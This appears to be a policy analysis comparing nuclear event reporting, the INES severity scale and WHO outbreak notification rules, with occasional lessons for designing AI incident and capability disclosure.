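The first phone call can be incomplete. While the event continues, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of later assessments and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". Disclosure rules rarely require people to report what they don't understand. Such a requirement would suit AI developers, who sometimes see a model do things they cannot explain.

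### Declaring an emergency

Every US nuclear plant's emergency plan has four classes of emergency. The lowest, a notification of unusual event, covers a possible drop in safety with no release that would need a response outside the plant. An alert means safety has fallen substantially or may do so. A site area emergency means systems needed to protect the public have failed or probably will. In a general emergency, severe damage to the reactor core has begun or is imminent, and radioactive material may escape from the containment building.

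After declaring any of these, the plant must first notify the state or local agencies that might have to close roads or evacuate a town, then the NRC immediately afterwards and within an hour of the declaration. For an alert or anything more serious, the plant must also activate a data link within the hour that sends readings from its computers to the NRC, so the agency does not have to depend entirely on what busy operators tell it over the phone.

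The hour starts when the plant declares an emergency, much as the four days for reporting a cyberattack start when the company decides the attack is material. The NRC, however, also limits how long the plant can take to decide. Its emergency planning rules require a plant to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing that conditions have passed a preset limit. The plan states many of these limits as instrument readings, such as a radiation level, which leaves a shift supervisor little room for long deliberation.

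This works because engineers have studied reactor accidents for decades and can say in advance which readings are dangerous. Nobody could have written a similar table for the attack on Change Healthcare, because the attack's importance depended on how many pharmacies and hospitals relied on that one company.

### A shrinking list

The NRC initially required operators to report any of 12 types of significant event within one hour. It issued that order in February 1980, eleven months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* describes three rounds of amendments, in 1983, 1992 and 2000, that clarified the list, dropped several categories, separated emergencies from other events and gave plants longer to report the less urgent ones.

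The NRC made the last round of changes to cut the burden of reporting events "of little or no safety significance", according to its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000). For stored nuclear fuel, the agency's staff had recommended in 1999 extending the deadline for the first report from four hours to eight and for the written report from 30 days to 60, similar to the changes proposed for reactors (NRC, 2003).

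In 2018 a petitioner asked the NRC to stop requiring phone reports of non-emergency events. The agency's staff instead drafted a rule that would remove six of these requirements. They argued that some reports concerned events that were unimportant to safety or needed no prompt action, and that the NRC could follow other events through its existing processes.

The NRC estimated that the draft rule would save its own staff about $5.1 million and the industry about $4.0 million over the period of the analysis, in undiscounted 2023 dollars. Some local governments would face small extra costs because they rely on the same notices. The savings are modest for an industry that runs more than 90 reactors, and the largest share goes to the agency that receives the reports. This fits the earlier point that the right threshold depends partly on how many reports the recipient can handle.

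The effort continued in September 2026, when the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations. The proposal includes an update to the reporting of nonemergency events, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The separate rules for newer reactor designs, also in the eCFR, keep the division into one-, four- and eight-hour reports.

The agency could make such cuts item by item because it had decades of reports in each category and could see which categories had ever led it to act. A new scheme for AI would have no such record, which is a reason to start with a longer list than regulators expect to keep, provided that they review it.

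### Warning other countries

National reporting rules do little to warn people in other countries. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet authorities were slow to tell anyone. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force a month later. The convention has 136 parties, including the WHO and three other international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

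The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires notification when an accident at a reactor, or at another listed facility or activity, has released radioactive material or is likely to. The accident must also have caused, or be capable of causing, an "international transboundary release that could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

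The country where this happens must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any states that the release may affect, giving the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows at that point about the cause, the release, the weather and its measures to protect people, and send updates later. Each party to the treaty must also keep a contact point available at all times.

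A government must warn its neighbours once a release of radiation is likely, even if none has reached them. But the treaty sets no deadline in hours for a warning given "forthwith", and it does not define "radiological safety significance". In practice, the government that had the accident decides whether the accident meets the test, and it may have strong reasons to hope that it doesn't.

Enforcement is weak too. If two countries disagree about what the Convention required, either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country may opt out of both when it joins. The treaty sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. It also omits nuclear weapons from its list of facilities and activities, so each government can decide whether to report an accident involving them.

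Many serious accidents would fall outside the duty. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 on INES, but the plant is more than 300 kilometres from Canada and very little radioactive material escaped. If the Convention had existed then, the US government could plausibly have decided that it had no obligation to notify anyone.

### How the scale works

INES dates from 1990. Several accidents in the previous decade had attracted international press coverage, and officials had no common way to explain how serious each one was. Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency drew on national scales in France and Japan, with earthquake scales as a model. They aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below it. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents".

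| Level | Name | Release to the air, as terabecquerels of iodine-131 | Another way to reach this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | More than about 50,000 | None |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Radiation kills a few tens of people |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | More than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | Radiation kills one person |
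| 3 | Serious incident | No release band | Someone suffers radiation burns |
| 2 | Incident | No release band | A worker exceeds the annual dose limit |
| 1 | Anomaly | No release band | A minor failure of safety provisions |
| 0 | Below scale | No release band | No safety significance |

Raters grade an event's impact in three areas: people and the environment, the barriers and controls inside a facility, and defence in depth. The highest grade becomes the rating for the whole event.

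For large accidents, the effect on people and the environment depends on how much radioactive material escaped. Some substances are far more harmful than others, so raters convert each one into the quantity of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. One terabecquerel (a trillion radioactive decays per second) of caesium-137 counts as 40 terabecquerels of iodine-131, and one of plutonium-239 counts as 10,000. Noble gases, which the body barely absorbs, count as almost nothing.

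A worked example in the manual closely resembles the 1957 fire in a weapons-plutonium reactor at Windscale, England. The fire released 500 to 700 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 of caesium-137. Multiplying the caesium by 40 gives 800 to 1,600, so the total is 1,300 to 2,300, well within Level 5.

The IAEA uses the release rather than the dose because a successful evacuation would otherwise make a serious accident look minor. In another of its examples, fuel overheats at a power station and the equivalent of 42 terabecquerels escapes. Police evacuate everyone within two kilometres, and nobody receives more than 1 millisievert, a dose too small to count on the scale. The event is rated Level 4 because of the release, but would be Level 0 if judged by doses alone.

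For smaller events, raters look at doses and the number of people who received them. If one member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts, the event is at least Level 2. If ten people do, it is Level 3, and if a hundred do, it is Level 4.

The area of barriers and controls applies only to facilities that hold a lot of radioactive material. It covers damage that stays inside the facility, such as melted fuel or a large spill on a laboratory floor. Without this area, a core melt contained within the building would be rated no higher than Level 3, which the IAEA considered too low for a failure of the main protection.

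Defence in depth is the use of several independent safety provisions, so that one failure does not cause an accident. In this area, raters consider events in which some of those provisions failed and the others worked. Most reported events are of this kind, and nearly all of them would rate zero on a scale of actual harm.

### Rating Three Mile Island

The IAEA lists Three Mile Island as Level 5. It also works through the rating of a very similar accident at an unnamed reactor. In that accident, a valve closed unexpectedly and cut off water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started as designed, but closed valves blocked their water. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, then stuck open without the operators knowing.

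Cooling water continued to escape as steam. The operators believed the system still held plenty of water, so they switched off the emergency pumps that were injecting more. Later they stopped the main cooling pumps, fearing damage from vibration. The fuel overheated, and more than 10% of it melted before they restored cooling. The containment building remained intact.

The effects on people and the environment add nothing to the rating. The highest dose that anyone outside the plant could have received was 0.8 millisieverts, workers' doses stayed well below the annual limit, and the release was orders of magnitude too small for Level 4.

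The damage inside the plant scored Level 5, because more than 10% of the fuel melted and anything above a few per cent is enough for that level in a power reactor. Failures of defence in depth can score at most 3, so they could not change the overall rating. That rating is the highest of the three results, which is 5.

Counting only injuries would have made this accident look trivial, and would have badly misinformed a resident who wanted to know whether to trust the plant.

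### Rating an event in which nothing happened

The pumps that cool a reactor need electricity. If the plant loses its grid supply, emergency diesel generators start up. One of the manual's examples is a reactor with four of these generators. An accident happens only if both the grid supply and the generators fail. The IAEA calls the loss of grid supply an initiator, meaning an event that makes the safety equipment necessary.

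If the grid supply fails and all four generators start, the event is Level 0 because the equipment worked as intended. An event is also Level 0 if one generator fails during a routine test while the other three and the grid supply remain available.

Suppose staff discover that all four generators have been out of action for a month. The grid supply never failed and the reactor ran normally. The fuel was undamaged, the plant released no radioactive material and nobody received any dose, so the event scores nothing in the other two areas. But the IAEA would probably rate it Level 3 for defence in depth if the plant had no other source of protection.

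The rating depends on how close the plant came to an accident. If a plant loses its grid supply once every 20 years on average, the chance of losing it in any given month is about 1 in 240. In the month being rated, the plant had no other protection, so losing the grid could have led to a core melt. Raters put the initiator (here, the loss of grid supply) into a broad category, such as "expected" if it is likelier than 1 in 100 per year, and judge how much of the necessary safety equipment was working. A table then gives the rating, so they do not need to calculate the probability.

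For reactors that are shut down and for most other nuclear facilities, raters instead assess how bad the accident would be if every safety layer failed, then count the independent layers that remained to prevent it. The rating is higher when the potential accident is worse and when fewer layers remained.

The NRC's rules for phone reports follow similar reasoning. A US plant that found all its generators out of action would have eight hours to report it, because the condition could have disabled a safety function. A single failed generator with working duplicates would not have to be reported under that rule. The two systems differ on the unplanned shutdown of a running reactor, which an operator must report within four hours even if every safety system works and the event rates as Level 0.

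Raters can raise a defence-in-depth rating by one level if the event shows one of three deeper weaknesses: common-cause failure, inadequate procedures or a poor safety culture. In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables several supposedly independent provisions, as contaminated fuel might disable all four of a plant's diesel generators. An increase from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most in practice, because countries are asked to share events internationally from Level 2.

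In some of its examples, the IAEA rates organisational failures on the scale even though there was barely any physical event. At one hospital, an inspector found that a technician's radiation badge had recorded 54 millisieverts in a single month. Investigators concluded that she had never received the dose, and a colleague may have been playing a trick. The IAEA still rates the event Level 1, because the hospital had failed to check its records and follow up the reading.

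Events without actual consequences can't be rated above Level 3, even if their initial rating is raised. The limit is lower for events involving weaker radioactive sources, such as those in some medical and industrial equipment. The cap keeps near misses from looking like disasters, but it also ranks an event that brought a plant within one failure of a catastrophe below an event in which radiation killed one person.

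The cap would cause more trouble for AI, because a capability notification may concern something that has harmed nobody. A scale with the same limit would place such a notification in the lower half no matter how dangerous the capability was. An official reading only the number could not tell a model that gives a hacker modest help from one that can break widely used encryption.

### Sharing a rating

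The IAEA asks countries to share events at Level 2 and above, and any event that attracts international public interest, within 24 hours if possible. Each participating country has a national officer who posts the rating, a description and any press releases on a public website. The officer for the United States has worked at the NRC, according to the NRC's *INES Rating Information and User's Manual*.

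When early information is too poor for a firm rating, a country may issue a provisional rating, then a final one with an explanation of any difference, according to *The International Nuclear Event Scale*, a short guide from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA). The provisional rating normally reflects only what has happened so far, so a reactor that is losing its cooling may have a low rating for the first few hours. Japan raised its rating of the 2011 Fukushima accident from 4 to 7 within a month.

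The IAEA warns officials not to base emergency decisions on INES. A high INES rating would come far too late to guide an evacuation. The NRC's emergency classes are based on what may be about to happen, so a plant can declare a general emergency before any radioactive material has escaped.

### What the scale leaves out

INES covers only the safety of civil nuclear and radiological activities. It excludes security events and malicious acts, so it does not rate the theft of a document from a plant or a deliberate attempt to expose people to radiation. The manual's examples do include missing radioactive sources that were probably stolen, but the rating is for the danger from an uncontrolled source rather than the crime.

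This exclusion limits what AI policymakers can borrow from INES. Much of the concern about new AI capabilities is about people deliberately using them to cause harm, for instance in cyberattacks. INES is a method for judging how close a machine came to an accident, and its three areas do not account for an attacker who studies the remaining safeguards and works around them.

The IAEA also advises against using INES to compare the safety records of plants or countries. Countries differ in how they publicise minor events, so a country with many Level 1 events may just be more open about them. Officials also find it hard to draw the line between Level 0 and Level 1 consistently. Events at Level 2 and above are too rare, and their number varies too much from year to year, for a useful comparison.

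### Objections to INES

The country where an event occurs usually rates it, and it may prefer a low number. The IAEA can reply that detailed criteria and dozens of worked examples limit the country's freedom to choose one. The national officer must also explain the rating on a form that officers in other countries can read and question. But the public can't see the form. A country can also avoid questions by not posting the event, so the check works best among governments that already intend to be honest.

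The top of the scale is also very coarse. The IAEA calculates that an accident matching Chernobyl would release the equivalent of 5.4 million terabecquerels of iodine-131, more than 100 times the Level 7 threshold. If the levels continued upwards in steps of ten, such an accident would be Level 9. Fukushima is also Level 7, although Japanese regulators initially put its release at roughly a tenth of Chernobyl's.

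The IAEA defends approximate boundaries by arguing that nobody can measure a large release accurately in the first days. That is a fair reason for wide bands, but it doesn't explain why the scale stops at 7. A better defence is that the public needs to know that an accident is among the worst ever, and finer distinctions can wait for the scientific reports. But people may assume that two accidents with the same number were equally bad.

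A more basic objection is that INES serves as both a measure of severity and a means of communication, and the two purposes conflict. The designers wanted to keep lesser events clearly separate from Chernobyl in the public's mind, which is a reasonable aim for communication but an unusual basis for calibrating a measurement. They also put very different kinds of events on one scale. Three Mile Island is a Level 5 because fuel melted, although the public received almost no radiation, while the Windscale fire is a Level 5 because of the radioactive material it released.

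Another Level 5 example in the manual matches the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where people took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine and shared out pieces of the glowing material inside. Four of them died. The accident's rating is based entirely on these deaths, since one death means Level 4 and more than three mean Level 5.

It is hard to say in what sense these three accidents were equally severe, or ten times as severe as a Level 4. The IAEA therefore advises countries to publish a plain description with every rating, including any injuries, the number of people exposed, their doses and any protective action. Readers can then see that one Level 5 accident ruined a reactor while another contaminated a neighbourhood.

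## When must a country notify the WHO of an outbreak?

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a binding agreement with 197 parties, a country must notify the WHO of any event on its territory that may be a public health emergency of international concern. Officials assess the event using the decision procedure in Annex 2 of the agreement, and the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing that assessment. The WHO later decides whether the event is such an emergency.

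Unlike nuclear engineers, health officials often can't list the danger signs in advance, because the next dangerous disease may be new.

### From a list of diseases to a test

The International Health Regulations (IHR) date from 1951, and for half a century they required countries to report only a few named diseases. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) recounts that only three remained after smallpox was eradicated in the late 1970s: cholera, plague and yellow fever. Such a list is easy to apply because a laboratory can test for each disease on it. But the list never included Ebola, which appeared in 1976, or AIDS, which appeared in 1981.

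The WHO began revising the IHR in 1995. In 2003 SARS, a severe and previously unknown lung disease, spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries, none of which had a duty under the IHR to report it. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, by Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, says the negotiations then sped up. Member states adopted the revised IHR in May 2005, and it took effect in June 2007.

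The new version covers any illness or medical condition, whatever its origin, that could significantly harm people. A reportable event can also be "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so a country may have to report a contaminated water supply before anyone falls ill. Baker and Fidler read the definition as including accidental and deliberate releases as well as natural outbreaks, so the IHR would cover malicious acts, which INES leaves out. The United States recorded the same interpretation when it accepted the agreement, but Iran objected that most countries had refused to write it into the text.

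### Two lists of diseases

Annex 2 still begins with a list of diseases for which a country must notify the WHO of even a single case: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. The case has to match the WHO's definition of the disease, but the country does not have to judge how much it matters. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so one case would mean that the virus had escaped from a laboratory or that someone had released it. A new subtype of influenza could start a pandemic because few people would be immune.

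Another list names diseases that a country must always assess but need not always report. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the full list: cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, and other diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue. It includes the diseases that countries once had to report automatically. The change makes sense for cholera, because a small outbreak in a country where it returns every rainy season may not concern anyone abroad, while a single case in a country that eliminated it decades ago might.

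Officials must assess any other event of potential international concern in the same way, including one with an unknown cause.

### The four criteria

The assessment consists of eleven questions under four criteria. The table paraphrases them from the text that the WHO's member states adopted in 2024.

| Criterion | Questions |
|---|---|
| Serious impact | Are there many cases or deaths for this place, time or population? Could the impact be high? Does the country need outside help? |
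| Unusual or unexpected | Is the event unusual, for instance because its cause is unknown? Is it unexpected, for instance because the country had eliminated the disease? |
| Significant risk of international spread | Is there a link to similar events abroad? Could anything carry the disease across a border? |
| Significant risk of travel or trade restrictions | Have similar events led to restrictions before? Could an imported or exported product be the source? Did the event happen at an international gathering or in a major tourist area? Have foreign officials or international media asked about it? |

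A country must notify the WHO if an event meets any two of the four criteria. One "yes" is enough to meet a criterion, so two "yes" answers to the eleven questions can be enough to require notification.

Officials applying Annex 2 count the criteria an event meets, without weighing one against another. This is cruder than the test in *Basic v. Levinson*, where a very large magnitude can make up for a low probability, but a duty officer can apply it with a few phone calls, even outside working hours. The questions still contain words such as "large" and "significant", and officials do not always answer them the same way.

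A need for outside help counts as serious impact, so the same outbreak may be reportable in a country with one overstretched laboratory but not in a country with twenty good ones. This seems right, since an outbreak is more likely to spread if the country where it starts can't control it.

The travel and trade criterion is odder because it concerns how other countries may react rather than how dangerous the disease is. An inquiry from a foreign journalist is enough to meet it. Like the NRC's rule on planned news releases, it keeps the authority informed when the public is worried, even without good reason.

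### An invented outbreak

Suppose six workers at a fruit-packing plant develop a high fever and kidney failure within ten days, and two of them die. The provincial laboratory rules out every disease on the two lists but can't identify the cause. None of the workers has been abroad recently, and nobody knows of similar cases in other countries.

Officials must apply the four criteria because the cause of the kidney failures is unknown. Six cases is a large number for one workplace, so the impact is serious, and the unknown cause makes the event unusual. The event therefore meets two criteria, which is enough to require the country to notify the WHO.

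The remaining answers can't change that result, but they would help the WHO. Nothing yet suggests a risk of international spread. If the plant exports fruit and investigators suspect the fruit is the source, the event also meets the criterion on travel and trade.

Suppose instead that the laboratory had immediately identified the cause as leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from water contaminated by rats. The town floods every year and always has some cases afterwards. Six cases at one plant may still count as serious, but the event is no longer unusual. If no one suspects the fruit and there is no sign of spread abroad, the event meets at most one criterion, and the country has no duty to notify.

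The country has to report the outbreak only while the outbreak is not understood. Under Item 1.05, by contrast, a company doesn't have to file until it knows enough to determine that an attack is material. The IHR's approach is better for dangers that may be new, although it leads to more reports of events that turn out to be ordinary.

### The 24-hour and 48-hour limits

A country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. On its own, this limit would have the same weakness as Item 1.05, because a government could postpone the deadline by delaying the assessment. Another annex therefore requires each country to be capable of assessing all reports of urgent events within 48 hours. An event is urgent if it has a serious health impact, or is unusual or unexpected and could easily spread.

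Baker and Fidler treat the 48 hours as a deadline for each assessment. The text of the regulations is a little weaker, because it lists assessment within 48 hours as one of the capacities that a country must build and maintain. Countries had until June 2012 to build these capacities, and some could obtain extensions to 2016.

In the fruit-packing example, suppose the first worker fell ill on 1 March. On 10 March a hospital doctor notices the pattern and calls the provincial health office, which sends an investigator to the plant and reports to the health ministry on 13 March. The ministry takes the full 48 hours to assess the report and finishes on 15 March. It then uses the full 24 hours and notifies the WHO on 16 March.

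The WHO thus hears of the outbreak 15 days after it began, and the two limits apply only to the last three days. No rule can set a deadline for a doctor to notice a pattern, and although local and provincial officials must pass on essential information "immediately", the IHR set them no limit in hours. Baker and Fidler expected most of the delay at these lower levels rather than between the national government and the WHO.

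The 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo fits that expectation. It involved Bundibugyo virus, one of several viruses that cause Ebola disease. According to the WHO Regional Office for Africa, response teams went to investigate after reports that four health workers had died within four days. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the virus on 15 May, and the government declared an outbreak the same day. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) reports 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths by 16 May. Ebola could hardly have reached that scale in a few days, so most of the delay probably occurred before the national government had anything to assess.

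A ministry can also delay notification by not finishing its assessment. Officials may say they are waiting for one more laboratory result, even though an unknown cause already counts towards notification. In the invented outbreak, a ministry that waited might have received a diagnosis of leptospirosis and then had nothing to report. It would still have broken the rules by waiting, but an outsider would have trouble proving it.

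A country sends the notice through its national focal point, an office the WHO must be able to reach at all hours. According to the WHO's *National IHR Focal Points*, this office need not make the assessment itself. In 2017 the WHO had round-the-clock contact details for 98% of focal points. Focal points that can be reached may still lack authority, however, and a committee that reviewed the response to an earlier Ebola outbreak recommended that they have enough seniority and access to senior officials to do their job.

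### After the first report

The first notice must describe any health measures the country has taken in response. The country must then keep sending the WHO timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information, including, where possible, laboratory results, the source of the risk, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the conditions affecting the disease's spread. When necessary, it must also report the difficulties it faces and the support it needs. The IHR set no interval for these updates.

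The first notice can be short because more information will follow. For the packing-plant outbreak, the ministry might at first report little beyond the six cases, the two deaths, the symptoms and the diseases that the laboratory has ruled out. Over the next week it could add the results of further tests and interviews with the workers' families.

A country that finds an imported case or contaminated imported goods that could spread disease internationally must also, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours of receiving the evidence. This deadline does not depend on an assessment. Uganda confirmed two imported Ebola cases on 15 and 16 May 2026, so the WHO would have had a second source even if the Congolese government had reported nothing.

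The words "as far as practicable" leave some room for refusal. When the United States accepted the IHR, it declared that it would not consider a notice practicable if that notice undermined its armed forces' ability to operate effectively.

### Notifying is not declaring

A country that notifies the WHO is only reporting that an event *may* be an international emergency. The WHO's Director-General decides whether it is one. Since September 2025, the Director-General can also declare a pandemic emergency, which is a more serious level.

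| Step | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The country | One case of an always-notify disease, or any two of the four criteria |
| Public health emergency of international concern | The WHO Director-General | An extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response |
| Pandemic emergency | The WHO Director-General | An international emergency from a communicable disease that also meets four further conditions |

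Baker and Fidler describe the notification test as highly sensitive and therefore not very specific. They expected that the WHO would not declare most notified events emergencies. It declared only eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024.

In an early trial, British investigators applied a draft of the test to 30 events from 2003, all important enough to have appeared in the surveillance bulletin for England and Wales. Twelve were reportable, including every event that the investigators considered a potential international emergency. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and came from a country with good laboratories, and the investigators worked from published accounts rather than the incomplete information that officials have on the first day.

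A low threshold is easier to accept when a report has modest consequences. A filing under Item 1.05 goes to the whole market, but a health ministry's notice goes first to the WHO, which normally does not share the information with other countries at that stage. The ministry also does not have to say that its country has caused an international emergency.

Before declaring an emergency, the Director-General must consult the country where the event is happening. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, an Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who can then declare an emergency even if the country objects.

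The 2026 Ebola epidemic went through these stages quickly. On 17 May, two days after the laboratory confirmed the virus, the Director-General declared an international emergency but found that the epidemic did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, according to the WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). This was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee, according to the news outlet Health Policy Watch. The committee later judged the risk to be high nationally and regionally but low globally. The WHO (2026) updated its recommendations in late November, after another committee meeting.

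A country must notify the WHO of an event that meets any two of the notification criteria, but an event is a pandemic emergency only if it meets all of a stricter set of conditions. The disease must be doing, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely within several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also call for rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

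Habibi and colleagues explain that the new level was a response to complaints that the WHO lacked the authority to declare a pandemic. They consider its legal consequences largely uncertain, because these may depend on a separate pandemic agreement. Countries rejected another proposed level, an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an international emergency but still need WHO recommendations.

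### What the 2024 amendments changed

Countries created the pandemic emergency category in a package of amendments they adopted in June 2024, after submitting more than 300 proposals. The package took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. It kept the 24-hour and 48-hour limits and barely changed Annex 2.

The European Commission's marked-up text shows one substantive addition to Annex 2. The events of unknown cause that officials must assess now explicitly include clusters of severe acute respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause", which describes the first COVID-19 cases in Wuhan in December 2019. The old wording already required officials to assess such clusters against the four criteria, so the addition mainly makes the duty harder to overlook. The always-notify list is unchanged and does not include COVID-19.

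Outside Annex 2, the amendments encourage countries more strongly to consult the WHO about events they do not have to notify. They also create a committee of all the parties to help countries carry out the IHR, but it must work in a "non-punitive" way. The IHR still set no penalty for a country that fails to notify.

By early 2026 eleven countries had rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because they first needed parliamentary approval, and they intended to withdraw their rejections once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political objections, mostly about sovereignty. In November 2025 the WHO was still processing reservations, by which a country accepts the amendments only in part. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia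 had rejected an earlier change to the timetable, so the amendments were not due to take effect for them until September 2026.

These rejections make little difference to notification, because a country that rejects the amendments remains bound by the earlier version, which has the same disease lists, four criteria and 24-hour deadline. Their legal position would be less clear if the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, since those countries have not accepted that level of alert.

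## What happens when it is unclear whether the threshold was crossed?

Trained officials often reach different answers when they apply the same reporting rule to the same facts. To measure how often, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, sent ten short descriptions of invented events to countries' national focal points. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 focal points replied. They judged whether each event met each of the four Annex 2 criteria (serious impact, unusualness, risk of international spread, and risk of travel or trade restrictions), and then whether a country would have to notify the WHO.

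Median agreement on whether to notify was 78%. Large majorities of focal points would have notified the WHO of six of the events, including a case of wild polio. They were split almost evenly on the other four, with only about 55% giving the more common answer.

Seven public health experts judged the same events, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of the seven gave it. By that standard, five events were notifiable and four were not, while the experts could not agree about an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. The median focal point identified four of the five notifiable events but correctly left out only two of the four non-notifiable ones. Those four were also the events that divided the focal points.

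### What officials disagreed about

Focal points disagreed most often about the risk of international spread. They were almost evenly divided on ten of the 36 judgements about individual criteria, and five of those ten concerned international spread. One of the invented events was a pneumonia that resembled SARS and had killed health workers. A disease like that could spread worldwide, but the examples in Annex 2 give more weight to the circumstances of an outbreak than to how easily the disease spreads.

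Focal points also disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue was serious, since Annex 2 gives no number of cases. Another event involved *Klebsiella* bacteria that resisted every antibiotic. Most respondents considered it serious, so the decision depended on whether it was unusual. Such infections were rare at the time, but doctors had long expected resistance to increase. Focal points agreed more when common sense was enough to judge, for instance, that high levels of arsenic in drinking water are serious or that burns from an explosion will not spread abroad.

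Under the rule, an event meeting any two criteria is notifiable, but 64% of focal points broke the rule at least once, and the breaches affected 15% of all their assessments. The breaches seem to have made the assessments more accurate. If all focal points had followed the rule strictly, the median one would have correctly left out only one of the four events that were not notifiable, without catching significantly more of the notifiable ones. Officials apparently overruled the count of criteria when it gave a silly result. A government could also overrule it to avoid an embarrassing report.

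A survey of short written cases can't show how often that happens. The respondents risked nothing by saying that they would notify the WHO, which had paid for the study, and some may have thought that an unnecessary report looked better than a missed one. They all worked from the same fixed facts, whereas officials in a real outbreak have to reassess as new cases arrive, and ministers may take part in the decision. Haustein and colleagues point out that a WHO audit had found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information, so officials could score well in the survey while their countries reported little.

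### Annex 2 on real events

Researchers later tested Annex 2 on 175 events from the history of emerging diseases. An investigator applied the four criteria using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Notifiable under Annex 2 | 44 | 80 |
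| Not notifiable | 2 | 49 |
| Total | 46 | 129 |

The investigator identified 96% of the events that mattered but excluded only 38% of the others. About one notification in three would have been worth the WHO's attention. A health agency can accept that ratio if it receives few reports, and missing an epidemic is far worse than reading two unnecessary notices.

The investigator's judgements matched the experts' only half the time on seriousness, 58% of the time on unusualness and 81% of the time on international spread. The focal points had trouble with that last criterion, but the two results measure different things. Only one person applied the criteria to the historical events, so the test could not show disagreement between assessors. The test also put every event through Annex 2, including many that a real ministry would have dismissed at once, which probably makes false alarms look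 more common than they would be in practice.

Anema, Druyts and colleagues, in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, asked 133 focal points about their practice around the time of the ten-event survey. Of those who answered the question, 95% said Annex 2 was always or usually useful for deciding whether to notify, but the WHO's records showed few notifications.

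The researchers suggest that vague wording may be partly responsible. Broad criteria give an official more room to decide that an event doesn't count, although people had assumed they would lead countries to report too much. Anema and colleagues recommend publishing more worked cases, because an official who can point to a similar event has a better argument against a superior who would rather not report. About two-thirds of the focal points wanted more such cases, and half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases.

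This explanation is plausible but untested. Clearer wording would not remove every delay. About 40% of focal points needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying the WHO. In a survey ten years later, 28% said they usually took 48 to 72 hours to notify after deciding an event was notifiable, although the IHR allow 24.

### Asking before deciding

Under Article 8 of the IHR, a country that lacks the information to complete the Annex 2 assessment can tell the WHO about the event anyway and ask for advice. The 2024 amendments strengthened the wording from "may" to "should".

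In the *Klebsiella* example, a ministry could have described the patients to the WHO on the first day, without first deciding whether resistance was still unusual. If the infections had turned out to be unimportant, the ministry would not have raised a false alarm, because it would never have claimed that the event met the threshold. WHO staff also hear from many countries, so they may notice that two ministries are unsure about the same disease.

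Consultation works best with governments that want help. A government that hopes to hide an outbreak won't ask, and one that wants more time can claim to be unsure about an event it should report. Even honest officials may hesitate. In Anema and colleagues' survey, 28% of the focal points worried that early contact with the WHO would attract unnecessary media attention.

### Reporting now and withdrawing later

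If staff at an American nuclear plant are unsure whether a fault is reportable, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) policy is that they should report it. If engineers later find that the event was not reportable, the plant calls again to withdraw the report and explain why. The NRC sets no deadline for withdrawals, and it publishes the withdrawn notice with the explanation.

Suppose an emergency cooling pump with no duplicate fails a test. The plant has eight hours to report the failure, but its engineers may need three weeks to calculate whether the weakened pump would still have delivered enough water in an accident. The shift supervisor phones the NRC within the eight hours. If the engineers later conclude that the pump would have delivered enough water, the plant withdraws the report.

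When nuclear plants report an event before they are sure it crossed the threshold, and withdraw the report if it didn't, the regulator gets the earliest warning but also more false alarms. These do fairly little harm because the recipients are specialists who know that a first report may be wrong. The withdrawals are also useful, because if plants keep reporting and then withdrawing one category of event, its threshold is probably too low.

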